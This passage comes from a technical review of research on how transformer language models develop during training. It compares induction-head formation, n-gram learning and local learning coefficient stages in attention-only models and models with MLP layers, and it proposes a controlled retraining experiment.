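Comparisons in tokens therefore support the loose conclusion that induction heads form early, usually within the first few billion tokens, in models with and without MLP layers. A difference of a few hundred million tokens between two separately trained models would not be evidence that MLP layers have an effect. Measuring such an effect requires a pair of models trained with the same settings, and only Olsson and colleagues provide one here.

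### Do bigrams and n-grams still come before induction?

The attention-only model learned bigrams first, then common n-grams, then induction. For models with MLP layers, the evidence about this order comes from separate studies, most of which measured either n-grams or induction heads.

The n-gram evidence is about behavior. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, describe a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters from five random seeds and compared its predictions with n-gram frequencies in the training data. The predictions first resembled the frequencies of single tokens, and later those of progressively longer n-grams.

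One weakness in the evidence for LM2 is that the n-grams Hoogland and colleagues measured were mostly pieces of words split by their small vocabulary. The move toward longer n-grams in an ordinary GPT-2 model suggests that the order in which LM2 learns them is not just a side effect of that tokenizer. It doesn't show that the model finishes learning bigrams before starting on longer patterns, because correlations with both could rise together for much of training.

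Belrose and colleagues took a different approach to the same question in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They generated artificial text from n-gram counts in Pythia's training data. Text generated from bigram frequencies has realistic pairs of neighboring tokens but no other structure, so a model that relies on bigrams should predict it about as well as anything can. Once the model starts to use longer patterns, which the text lacks, its loss on this text should rise again. Measuring the loss at each checkpoint on text generated from one- to four-gram statistics therefore shows which kind of regularity the model is relying on. The method covers only contiguous n-grams, and Belrose and colleagues left patterns with gaps, such as "prevent … from", for later work. The method therefore misses many of the multigrams that attention heads memorize in the two-layer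 model.

Artificial languages give cleaner but narrower evidence. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with MLP layers to complete sentences from a made-up grammar with eight symbols. With such a grammar, one can calculate the best possible loss for a model that uses only the last few tokens, or only a certain amount of sentence structure. The loss fell in steps that lined up with these values. The models used bigram and trigram statistics first, mainly in their early layers, and wider context later. But they had to predict only the last token of each sentence, and Parley's account concerns grammatical structure, not copying, so the study offers little evidence about when induction heads would appear.

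The link between simple statistics and induction is best supported for bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of them by Olsson and colleagues, as finding that induction heads emerge after models learn bigrams. Olsson and colleagues also found that, at least in small models, the loss seems to first diverge from that of a one-layer model at the phase change. Until then, the deeper models had gained little from anything that requires two layers.

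It is less certain whether models also learn common longer n-grams before induction. A one-layer model can learn some of them, so the loss curves are compatible with that order but don't establish it. Models may also keep getting better at predicting longer n-grams well after induction heads have formed. Li used Pythia's public checkpoints, as did Belrose and colleagues, so a researcher could measure n-gram learning and induction in the same runs without training a new model.

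### Where n-grams are stored

This evidence about order doesn't show whether the n-grams are stored in attention heads or in MLP layers. A model that stores "uses Linux" in a head and one that stores it in a neuron can give "Linux" the same probability after "uses", and their n-gram curves would then be identical. Michaelov and colleagues mention that Chang and Bergen (2025) found circuits for bigrams inside Pythia models, which is a step toward locating stored statistics. But bigrams are the least useful case here because they need no attention. It is still an open question how much of the memorization of longer phrases happens in the heads.

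Previous-token and induction heads clearly exist in models with MLP layers, and Li's ablations connect them in the expected way. The studies of head formation described here did not look for multigram heads, which made up 11 of the 16 heads in the two-layer model. Finding heads that are neither previous-token nor induction heads would not be enough to show that multigram heads exist in models with MLP layers, because the multigram category was defined partly by exclusion.

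### Why head scores cannot reveal the LLC stages

Attention scores and losses are evidence of the order in which a model learns bigrams, n-grams and induction, but not of whether its LLC curve plateaus between them. A model could learn all three in the order of LM1, LM2 and LM4 without any such plateaus.

LM3 is the hardest stage to detect this way. A fall in the LLC sets it apart, while the previous-token scores rise both during and after it. A rising previous-token score in Pythia is therefore just as compatible with a model that has no such stage.

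Pythia's public checkpoints may also be too far apart to measure a stage like LM3. In the two-layer model, LM3 lasted from about 0.67 to 0.87 billion tokens. Pythia has checkpoints at 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens but none in between, so none would fall within a stage of the same length at the same point in training.

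## Loss-landscape measurements on transformers that have MLP layers

Researchers have used the LLC to divide the training of one transformer with MLP layers into stages, but that transformer learned linear regression, not language. They have also measured the loss landscape of the Pythia language models, though not to find such stages. No one appears to have published a direct replication of stages LM1 to LM5 in a language model with MLP layers. The existing studies still show whether the LLC and related measures work in transformers with MLP layers and what those measures respond to.

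### A regression transformer with five stages

Hoogland and colleagues trained their second transformer on in-context linear regression. Each input has a hidden vector t of four numbers and contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is the dot product t · x plus some noise. If t = (2, 0, −1, 0) and x = (1, 3, 1, 0), then y is about 1. The model has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Every input has a new t, so the model has to infer t from the pairs.

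The model has 51,717 parameters and two blocks, each with four attention heads followed by an MLP layer of 64 neurons. The MLP layers in this test are fairly small. They are no wider than the residual stream, whereas those of a standard transformer are usually four times as wide, and they hold about a third of the parameters instead of the usual two thirds.

The plateaus of the LLC curve again gave five stages:

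| Stage | Steps | Change in estimated LLC | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | In-context learning develops |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Predictions for unusually large inputs get worse, and many layer-norm weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Both changes continue, and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
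| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

LR1 resembles the language model's first stage, in which it learned bigrams. The average t is zero, so the best guess without context is y = 0. Shortly after LR1 ends, the model's average squared prediction falls to 0.1, less than the variance of the noise.

In-context learning develops during LR2, but not all at once. Hoogland and colleagues measured how much the model improves between the first and fourth examples and between the fourth and eighth. When it starts to improve on the early examples, it temporarily gets worse on the later ones. The gain from the later examples levels off around step 23,000, in the middle of LR2, while the gain from the early ones keeps growing until the end of training. A single LLC stage can therefore contain several developments, some of which can continue after the stage ends.

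Near the end of LR2, several attention heads settle into patterns that no longer depend on the input. One attends to the previous token, and others attend to earlier x or y values. But an induction circuit would not help the model, because copying what followed an earlier token would not give the next y. Results from the regression model can therefore show that stage division works with MLP layers present, but not whether LM3 and LM4 would appear.

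### How solid are the regression stages?

All five stages appeared in five training runs with different seeds, and the curves varied very little. The sampling was more thorough than for the language model. Each checkpoint had 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 steps discarded, whereas the language model had 20 chains of 200 steps.

The pull toward the checkpoint also distorts the LLC estimates less for the regression model than for the language model. For the loss u², whose true LLC is 1/2, the language model's settings give an estimate of 0.15. Hoogland and colleagues' description implies two different values of nβ for the regression model, about 67 and 148, which would give estimates of 0.33 and 0.41.

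Repeating the sampling with other random seeds changed the regression model's LLC estimates by 4.2 on average (one standard deviation). The falls in LR3 and LR4 are clearly larger than that, but the rise in LR5 is only 3.56. Using the same random noise at every checkpoint should still make differences between checkpoints more reliable than expected from the 4.2 figure alone.

The regression run is harder to interpret than the language run because its learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, while the language model's stayed constant. The peak comes in the middle of LR4, so the schedule may have influenced the later part of the LLC curve. It can't easily explain the first three boundaries, which all come while the learning rate is still rising steadily.

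The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature was falling while the LLC was still rising, and late in LR3 curvature started rising again while the LLC was falling. The loss clearly shows two of the boundaries, at the ends of LR1 and LR2.

### Why the LLC falls in LR3 and LR4

The estimated LLC rises by about 170 by the end of LR2, then falls by a third of that amount over the next two stages, even though the model is still improving on typical inputs. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that a collapse of the layer-norm weights explains part of the fall.

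Layer normalization also multiplies each of the residual stream's 64 coordinates by a learned weight. If that weight and the matching bias are both zero, the next layer receives zero for that coordinate, so its weights on that coordinate can take any value without changing the output.

When a coordinate collapses in the layer norm before the first attention block, it frees the 192 weights that multiply that coordinate, 64 in each of the query, key and value matrices. If the data had fully determined all of them, freeing them would lower the LLC by 192/2 = 96. The true effect must be smaller, because many of these weights are already partly free, but a few collapsed coordinates could plausibly account for a fall of 56.

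In the regression model, the collapse begins in the final layer norm, where most of the weights go to zero during LR3 and LR4, so that the model's prediction depends on only a few coordinates. The collapse later spreads to other layer norms, especially the one before the first attention block. It happened without weight decay or dropout, so something in ordinary training must favor it.

The explanation remains a conjecture. Hoogland and colleagues point out that their argument requires the weights to become exactly zero, and that they don't know how much of the fall it explains. The sampler also changes the layer-norm weights. With the published localization strength, a weight that has no effect on the loss varies with a standard deviation of about 0.12. They count a layer-norm weight as collapsed when it is below 0.1, so the sampler can partly undo the collapse while measuring its effect.

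The MLP layers probably don't cause the collapse, since it starts in a layer norm that feeds the output, and attention-only models also have layer norms. The regression model had already learned to use its context when its LLC fell, whereas the language model's small LLC fall in LM3 came before its induction heads formed. A falling LLC therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

### From a general solution to a memorized one

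In the regression task above, every input had a new t. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll and colleagues, instead drew t from a fixed list of M vectors, which a model can memorize. They trained a larger two-layer transformer, with 2.65 million parameters, for many values of M between 1 and 32,768, and with an unlimited supply of vectors.

The model can solve this task in two ways. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large values, estimates t from the examples alone and works for any t. The memorizing solution compares the examples with every vector on the list and averages them, giving the most weight to the vectors that fit best. It is more accurate on the training distribution but fails for vectors not on the list.

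For lists of up to 128 vectors, the model ended up close to the memorizing solution. For lists of 16 to 128 vectors, it first moved toward ridge regression, so its loss on new vectors fell and then rose. For lists of 362 or more, it reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with Watanabe's tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. If they are right, the estimated LLC of the memorizing solution should rise with the length of the list and exceed that of ridge regression at roughly the length where the temporary ridge phase begins to appear. Their estimates show this crossing, but the LLC of the memorizing solution stops rising above 32 vectors, perhaps because the model only approximates that solution. The theory also predicts that the model should always switch from ridge regression to memorizing eventually, but with long lists it never did.

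Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models, so they did not test for plateaus during training. Their results still support the theory behind the stages, because the model moves toward lower loss and higher LLC, unlike in LR3 and LR4.

### Influence between tokens in Pythia

The landscape measurements closest to the induction results come from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They studied how giving one token more weight in training would change the loss on another. Their measure, the Bayesian influence function, uses SGLD to sample weights near a checkpoint, as LLC estimation does, and records the loss on every token. For tokens i and j, the influence is

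influence = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

A negative value means that giving i more weight should lower the loss on j.

The theory predicts that influence can peak during a transition. Suppose the posterior has probability p in one region and 1 − p in another. Switching between the regions changes the losses on both tokens, and this adds

p(1 − p) · (difference in loss on i) · (difference in loss on j)

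to the covariance. If an induction circuit lowers both losses by 2 nats, the added term is 1 when p = 0.5, 0.36 when p = 0.9 and only 0.04 when p = 0.99. The peak should be largest for the tokens whose losses change most in the transition, so it could also help to identify what the model is learning.

Lee and colleagues first checked the measure on a small linear network that learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The example "dog" at first helps the network learn about "sparrow", because both are animals, but later hinders that learning. Retraining the network without "dog" gave the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when the example's influence was at its peak.

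Lee and colleagues grouped tokens into classes and averaged the influence between them in Pythia. Among tokens that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, the influence begins to change at about training step 128, grows until roughly step 30,000 and then declines. Lee and colleagues connect this with Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that Pythia's induction circuit developed similarly over training.

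The timing fits the theory only loosely. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the influence starts to change at 0.27 billion tokens and peaks at about 63 billion, long after the 1 to 4 billion tokens in which Li saw the induction circuit form. The peak therefore does not mark the phase change as defined by prefix-matching scores.

Pythia's public checkpoints are far apart, so Lee and colleagues retrained Pythia-14M for 20,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Using artificial texts with repeated patterns, they found that the influence of induction tokens rises sharply while the model learns the induction circuit. This is good evidence that the circuit's formation affects the loss landscape of a language model with MLP layers.

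They also gave induction patterns more weight at different times in training. Adding the weight once the circuit had begun to form sped up the formation of induction heads considerably more than adding it earlier. This shows that the influence curve can help predict when data matter, which is more than a correlation between two curves. It doesn't show that degeneracy causes the heads to form, because the experiment changed the data and not the degeneracy of the landscape.

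The influence between opening and closing brackets (and similar tokens) changes sign during training. Early on, each class helps the model predict the other, presumably because both behave like punctuation. Soon afterward, each starts to hinder prediction of the other as the model learns to tell them apart. The attention-only model also learned bracket matching gradually, but influence between tokens doesn't show which heads or MLP layers match brackets.

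None of this tests the LLC plateaus. Influence and the LLC could both change during the same transition, but a peak in influence doesn't imply a plateau in the LLC.

### Estimates without a known circuit

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, with further checks on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It sorted tokens in context into 510 clusters, which extends the earlier maps of tokens in the attention-only model to a model with MLP layers. The clusters group tokens, so they don't show whether Pythia's attention heads fall into the same types as the heads of the two-layer model.

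In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2026), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest of which is about 2,000 times the size of the two-layer language model. Estimates at this scale are harder to interpret than to compute. Ji, Wang and Sun write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) that earlier ones covered either whole models or components whose roles no one had established independently.

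### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues compared the loss landscape of Pythia-1B with a circuit they had found by other means. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 components. They measured every component at all 154 public checkpoints. Much of the work on the attention-only model similarly compared LLCs with known heads, but this preprint is the most detailed comparison so far in a language model with MLP layers.

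The task was to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The fully trained model predicts the correct closing bracket about 60 percent of the time. In most of its mistakes, it predicts an opening bracket, which would often be legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86 percent of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit through ablations, path patching and other interventions, without using the landscape. It has 26 components, which they assign to five steps of the computation:

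| Step in the computation | Heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each bracket | 8 | 1 |
| Update the record of open brackets | 3 | 5 |
| Read which type has to be closed | 5 | 0 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | 0 | 1 |
| Shape the final prediction | 0 | 3 |

In a test of these roles, removing the part of the components' output that stores the record of open brackets lowered accuracy from 61 to 15 percent, while removing random parts of the same size left it almost unchanged.

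This result is relevant to the multigram circuit in the attention-only model, whose best-supported example also involved nested brackets but could use only attention heads. In Pythia-1B, most of the components that update the record of open brackets are MLP layers, but the components that read the required bracket type are all attention heads, and attention is still needed to bring the information to the right position. The comparison is loose because Pythia-1B has eight times as many layers and its circuit was identified using strings that contain little except brackets.

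### Measuring each component's landscape

To avoid estimating LLCs away from a minimum of the loss, Ji and colleagues replaced the loss. For each component, they measure

K(u) = average KL divergence between the predictions at the checkpoint and the predictions after moving the component's weights by u

This is zero when u is zero and is never negative, so every checkpoint is at a minimum of K. However, K measures how tightly the weights determine the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are right, so an LLC based on K is a different quantity from one based on the training loss.

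For small u, K is approximately quadratic. Its second derivatives form the Fisher information matrix, and each eigenvalue μ of this matrix gives the curvature in one direction. Ji and colleagues summarize the matrix in two ways. The Fisher trace adds up the curvatures, and they use half of this sum. The other summary is the LLC estimate for a quadratic landscape,

½ · Σ sμ / (1 + sμ)

where s grows as the sampling puts more weight on K or allows larger moves. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so for large s the formula approximately counts the constrained directions and multiplies by 1/2.

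Half the trace and the LLC estimate can respond differently to the same change in curvature. With s = 1 and two directions of curvature 100 and 1, half the trace is 50.5 and the LLC estimate is 0.745. Doubling the larger curvature nearly doubles half the trace, to 100.5, but raises the estimate only to 0.748. Doubling the smaller one instead raises half the trace only to 51, but raises the estimate to 0.83. The trace mainly reflects how strongly the predictions depend on the weights, while the LLC estimate mainly reflects how many directions matter.

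### Standard sampling moves the weights too far

Ji and colleagues also limited how far the sampled weights could be from the checkpoint. Among other conditions, the KL divergence had to stay below 0.02 nats, the cross-entropy could change by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy by at most two percentage points. When they drew small random moves directly instead of running SGLD, nearly all of the moves met these conditions.

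With standard settings, SGLD exceeds such limits. It moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back more strongly prevents this, but the samples then depend almost entirely on the pull rather than on the model.

The attention-only results have the same weakness. For the two-layer model, sampling typically raised the loss by about 4.6 nats, 46 times the change in cross-entropy that Ji and colleagues allow. By their standard, the estimates used to define LM1 to LM5 describe a much larger region than the one where the model still behaves normally.

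The stages may still be real. In Pythia-1B, a sampler that moves the weights too far mainly measures how the loss rises beyond its quadratic approximation, a trend that many components share. But its estimates also correlated at 0.46 with the development of the model's ability to track the distance to the last unclosed bracket. None of the measurements restricted to small moves followed that development. Large moves can therefore reveal real developments, but they are poor evidence about which component is responsible.

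Within the limits, the landscape of each component is almost perfectly quadratic. At a moderately large value of s, terms beyond the quadratic changed the LLC estimate by a median of 0.03 percent. The LLC's ability to distinguish losses such as u² and u⁴ therefore contributed almost nothing here. The estimate still contained information that the Fisher trace did not, because it counts directions, whereas the trace adds up their curvatures. This may also be why the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues did not show stages that the LLC revealed in the regression model.

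### Do changes in the landscape follow changes in function?

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then compared how this effect and the component's Fisher trace changed between neighboring checkpoints. They used a partial rank correlation, which compares the order of the changes after accounting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

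The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and 97 percent of the correlations were positive. The result held up on a second set of inputs. At first sight, this suggests that one could tell when a component becomes important by watching its landscape.

Most of the correlation came from a trend shared across the model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all components gave 0.50, almost the same as the original correlation. Pairing it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component still gave 0.26. The correlation was only slightly higher for the circuit's components (0.56) than for the rest (0.49). The Fisher trace therefore shows fairly well when causal effects are changing across the model, but gives little information about which component is changing.

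This is because a component's Fisher trace depends on the inputs it receives and on what later components do with its output. When Ji and colleagues split each change in the trace by source, the component's own weights accounted for only 21 percent, earlier components for 35 percent and later ones for 44 percent.

The refined LLC probably has a similar problem, even without MLP layers, because the rest of the model changes between checkpoints. A rise in one head's curve could therefore mean that another head has started to use the first head's output. In the attention-only model, the ablations and attention patterns make it less likely that such effects explain the differences between head types, but the LLC curves alone can't rule out this explanation.

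The LLC estimate for large s was more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the same component's causal effect and at only 0.13 with the median effect. However, it worked much better for components outside the circuit (0.47) than for those in it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. This raises the Fisher trace but adds no new directions to count.

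When stages are based on the LLC, a plateau would therefore not necessarily mean that a circuit has finished developing, because the curve could level off while the circuit is still becoming much stronger. Whether this happens for induction is unknown, because the result concerns bracket matching and single components.

A third measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output, closely followed the component's causal effect, with a correlation of 0.97 for changes. This is unsurprising, because scaling an output down by 5 percent is a mild version of setting it to zero, and the two should agree closely unless the model responds very unevenly.

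Measuring components one at a time can also miss functions that several components share. The eight first-layer heads can partly replace one another, so ablating all of them does far more damage than the separate ablations would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Measuring pairs of components helped only a little.

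At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. Wang and colleagues had found a similar agreement between refined LLCs and ablations in the attention-only model, so the agreement carries over to some extent. But the correlation dropped to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text, and different components may matter there. Even so, the drop is a reason for caution about conclusions based on artificial strings.

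### Which claims these studies test

None of the studies of models with MLP layers reports LLC stage boundaries that match the formation of an induction circuit. Researchers have reported such a match only in the attention-only language model. In that model, Wang and colleagues note that even composition between the circuit's heads, which grows gradually, changes pace near the boundary between LM3 and LM4.

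Nobody has yet grouped the heads of a model with MLP layers by their LLC curves to see whether the attention-only head types reappear. The work on the regression model comes closest in method, since that model has MLP layers and clear LLC stages, and Lee and colleagues come closest on induction. Ji and colleagues provide the best evidence about single components, but performance on their bracket task improves gradually over training, without a sharp transition.

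| Study | LLC plateaus | Induction timing | Head clusters | Multigram circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | Yes, five stages in five runs | No induction circuit expected | Not tested | Not tested |
| Carroll and colleagues | Not tested, LLC only after training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Not tested | Influence rises as the circuit forms | Not tested | Not tested |
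| Gordon and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Clusters of tokens, not heads | Not tested |
| Urdshals and colleagues | LLC estimates, but no match to LM1–LM5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | All heads measured, but not clustered | Related bracket circuit, with 10 MLP layers |

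## How to test the stages and head types in a model with MLP layers

The direct test would be to retrain the two-layer language model with an MLP layer after each attention layer and change nothing else. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although the models are small enough to train on a single GPU. The procedure is therefore a proposal, and its thresholds are judgment calls.

### Matching the models

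Hoogland and colleagues report 3,355,016 parameters for their model, and its published dimensions account for all of them:

| Part of the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1,280,000 |
| Position embedding | 262,144 |
| Two attention blocks | 527,360 |
| Final layer norm | 512 |
| Unembedding | 1,285,000 |

Each attention block has four 256 × 256 matrices, 1,024 biases and a layer norm with 512 parameters. The total of 263,680 equals the difference in parameter count between the one-layer and two-layer models.

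At the usual width, an MLP layer for this model has 1,024 neurons. Its two matrices of 262,144 weights each, 1,280 biases and layer norm add up to 526,080 parameters. Two such layers bring the model to 4,407,176 parameters, 31 percent more than the original. Any change in development could come from the MLP layers or from the extra size. These explanations can be separated by comparing the model with an attention-only one that has 24 heads of 32 dimensions per layer, which has 4,406,664 parameters, 512 fewer.

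| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP width | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 8 | – | 3,355,016 | Reproduce the known stages |
| MLP model | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 4,407,176 | Test the effect of MLP layers |
| Wide control | 2 | 24 | – | 4,406,664 | Separate size from architecture |
| One-layer MLP model | 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 3,617,416 | Show what the LLC does when no induction circuit forms |

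If the MLP model and the wide control depart from the baseline in the same way, size is the likely cause. If only the MLP model departs from it, the cause is probably the architecture.

The wide control is not perfectly neutral, because eight heads of 32 dimensions are enough to fill the 256-dimensional residual stream, and its 24 heads have to share that space. The extra heads also offer more places to store phrases. A useful additional control would keep the MLP layers but remove their activation function. It would have the same 4,407,176 parameters as the MLP model, but each MLP layer could only apply a linear map. If this control develops like the baseline, the nonlinearity must be responsible for any differences between the MLP model and the baseline.

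### Equal expressive power does not mean equal development

An attention-only transformer can, in principle, compute everything that a transformer with MLP layers can. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that a one-dimensional attention head can implement an MLP neuron. The construction adds a constant "bias token" to the input and lets each position attend only to itself and to that token.

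Suppose the neuron's input is 2. The head gives its own position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −2, which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The value is 2 at the position itself and 0 at the bias token, so the head outputs 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. This equals SiLU(2), where SiLU is a smooth activation function. Rescaling SiLU can bring it within about 0.02 of GELU, the activation function in GPT-2. A different rescaling can bring it arbitrarily close to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

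The construction needs one head per neuron, so each layer would need 1,024 extra heads in the MLP model and 49,152 in GPT-3, which already has 96. With an ordinary attention mask, the construction also needs enormous weights. Huben and Morris calculate that a value of over a billion would be sufficient for GPT-2, and they expect such weights to interact badly with common forms of regularization. They leave open whether such a model would train as well as a standard transformer.

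A one-weight example shows why the proof doesn't determine how a model develops. The models y = wx and y = u³x can express the same functions, since every number has a cube root. Suppose the correct answer is y = 0 and the loss is the squared error at x = 1. The first model's loss is w², so its LLC is 1/2, while the second's loss is u⁶, so its LLC is 1/6.

The two models also train differently. If the correct answer is y = x and both models start with a slope of 0.001, then u starts at 0.1. Gradient descent changes the second model's slope 9u⁴ times as fast as the first's, so the second model's slope initially changes more than a thousand times more slowly. The second model stays on a plateau and then improves quickly, while the first improves steadily from the start.

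The wide control therefore controls only for size. Its heads have 32 dimensions, an ordinary mask and no bias token, and training does not push them toward Huben and Morris's construction.

### Data, seeds and checkpoints

All the models should use the same training text, 5,000-token vocabulary, Shortformer position embedding and AdamW settings. Hoogland and colleagues built their models with TransformerLens, a public library that also supports MLP layers, so adding them takes little new code.

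For each seed, every model should train on the same texts in the same order. The baseline and the MLP model can also start with identical weights in the parts they share. This pairing removes some of the random variation that would otherwise hide a small effect.

The learning rate needs more care because the constant 0.001 that Hoogland and colleagues used for the attention-only model may not suit a model with MLP layers equally well. Running one or two seeds of each model at half and at double that rate would show whether the order of events depends on the learning rate.

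Five seeds per model would match the original study and give 20 runs. At six GPU hours per run, training would take 120 GPU hours, plus somewhat more for the larger models. Sampling would take more compute than training, since the original LLC curve alone took about 200 GPU hours. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains for their additional seeds and needed only about two TPU hours per run. A sensible compromise is to use full sampling for one seed of each model and fewer chains for the other four.

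Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps gives 20 checkpoints in LM3, which lasts 2,000 steps, but only nine in LM1. Saving every ten steps until step 2,000 and every 100 steps after that gives 680 checkpoints. These take up about 12 GB per run for the MLP model, so there is little reason to save fewer.

### Why raw LLC values do not compare across architectures

The LLC depends partly on how an architecture maps weights to functions, so an LLC of 120 for one architecture and 90 for another doesn't mean that the second model learned a simpler solution.

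A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v outputs v · relu(w · x). Multiplying w by any positive number a and dividing v by a leaves the output unchanged. Each neuron therefore has one direction in which its weights can move freely, and each such direction lowers the highest possible LLC by 1/2.

An attention head has far more free directions, with 1,024 in its query and key matrices and another 1,024 in its value and output matrices, for a total of 2,048. Hoogland and colleagues describe a similar symmetry in the output layer of their regression model, which appears when layer-norm weights there reach zero.

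The wide control has 32 more heads than the baseline, and these add 65,536 free directions. The 2,048 neurons of a ReLU model add only 2,048. The two models are almost the same size, yet these symmetries alone put their highest possible LLCs 31,744 apart. (Reordering the neurons also leaves the function unchanged, but this gives separate copies of the solution and no new direction to move in, so it doesn't affect the LLC.)

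GELU lacks ReLU's exact rescaling symmetry. For an input of 1, GELU gives 0.84, but doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one gives 0.98. ReLU gives 1 both times. For large inputs the two functions nearly agree, so a GELU neuron can have an almost flat direction. Whether that direction counts as free in an estimate depends on how far the sampler moves.

Symmetries also affect the LLC estimate within a single architecture. Suppose a one-neuron model has the loss (vw − 1)², which is zero whenever vw = 1. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, exact sampling gives an estimate of about 0.23 at w = v = 1 and about 0.44 at w = 4, v = 1/4, even though the function is the same and the true LLC is 1/2 at both points. At w = 10, v = 1/10, the sampler would diverge with the published step size.

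Training can move a model along such a curve, and weight decay tends to pull w and v toward equal size. The measured LLC can therefore drift during training even while the model's function stays the same. This is another reason to record the size of each component's weights at every checkpoint.

The comparison should use the shape and timing of the curves. One can divide each curve by its own range, then find where it rises, falls and levels off, and what else changes at those steps.

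### Recalibrating the sampler

Calibration should begin with the baseline, because its LLC curve is known. Hoogland and colleagues give the two-layer model's localization strength as 100 in their text and 200 in their list of settings, but both numbers may describe the same sampler because their update formula contains a factor of two. Reproducing the known LLC changes, such as the rise of 26.4 during LM1, would settle which value to use.

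Each architecture then needs its own sweep, at early as well as late checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues sweep over the weight on the gradient (εnβ/2), the pull toward the checkpoint (εγ/2) and the variance of the noise (ε), which lets a researcher change one without changing the others. In their regression model, the batch size had a negligible effect on the estimates, and so did the amount of sampling data once it was large enough, so the sweep probably doesn't need to vary either.

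Tuning the localization until the sampled loss rises by the same amount in both architectures would make their LLC estimates equal by construction at the checkpoint used for tuning, because each estimate is nβ times that rise. The estimates at other checkpoints would still be informative.

It is safer to run the sampler twice, once with identical settings for every model and once with settings matched at the final checkpoint. A boundary should count only if it appears in both runs. A third run could keep the samples within the limits of Ji and colleagues, where the model still makes nearly the same predictions. This would show which plateaus depend on samples outside those limits.

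### Measuring the MLP layers

The experiment should include refined LLCs for MLP layers as well as heads. An MLP layer has 525,568 parameters (excluding layer norm), 16 times as many as a head. Its LLC estimate could be higher simply because it has more directions to constrain.

Splitting each MLP layer into 16 groups of 64 neurons gives each group almost the same number of parameters as an attention head. A neuron has 256 incoming weights, a bias and 256 outgoing weights, so a group has 32,832 parameters, compared with 32,864 for a head. Neurons have no natural order, so one would group those that respond to similar tokens and compare the results with those from random groups.

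Wang and colleagues used 800 gradient steps for each head at each checkpoint. Taking a checkpoint every 250 steps until step 20,000 and every 1,000 steps after that gives 110 checkpoints. If the 200 GPU hours for the original whole-model curve covered 500 checkpoints, 16 heads and two whole MLP layers would take about 160 GPU hours per run. Splitting the MLP layers into groups would raise that to about 420, so it makes sense to start with whole layers and split them only in one or two runs.

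If MLP layers take over storing phrases, the refined LLCs of those layers should rise while the model learns common n-grams. But the LLC curves alone can't show where the phrases are stored, since each curve also depends on the rest of the model.

### Distinguishing storage from transport

Ordinary ablation can't locate the phrases either, but path patching can show whether a head stores "prevent … from" or only brings "prevent" to an MLP layer. For a head in the last attention layer, only two routes to the output remain, a direct one and one through the final MLP layer:

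1. Remove the head's output from what the MLP layer receives, but leave the direct route intact.
2. Restore it there and remove it from the direct route instead.
3. Compare how much the loss on "from" rises in each case.

If most of the increase in loss comes from step 1, the head supplies information that the MLP layer turns into a prediction. If most comes from step 2, the head itself raises the logit of "from". The loss may also rise in both steps, which would mean that the model stores the phrase in both the head and the MLP layer. First-layer heads have more routes to the logits, because second-layer heads can also read their output.

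The multigram category needs a stricter definition for this experiment. Under the relative rule that Wang and colleagues used, a head with 30 percent bracket patterns and 40 percent unexplained positions can count as a bracket head. To test whether a type exists, it would be safer to require a minimum share, such as 50 percent, and leave heads below it unlabeled.

Wang and colleagues also name several constructions they did not analyze, including "as … as", "if … then" and "so … that". These would make a good held-out test. Researchers could finalize their methods on the published examples and then see whether the same heads or neuron groups handle the new constructions.

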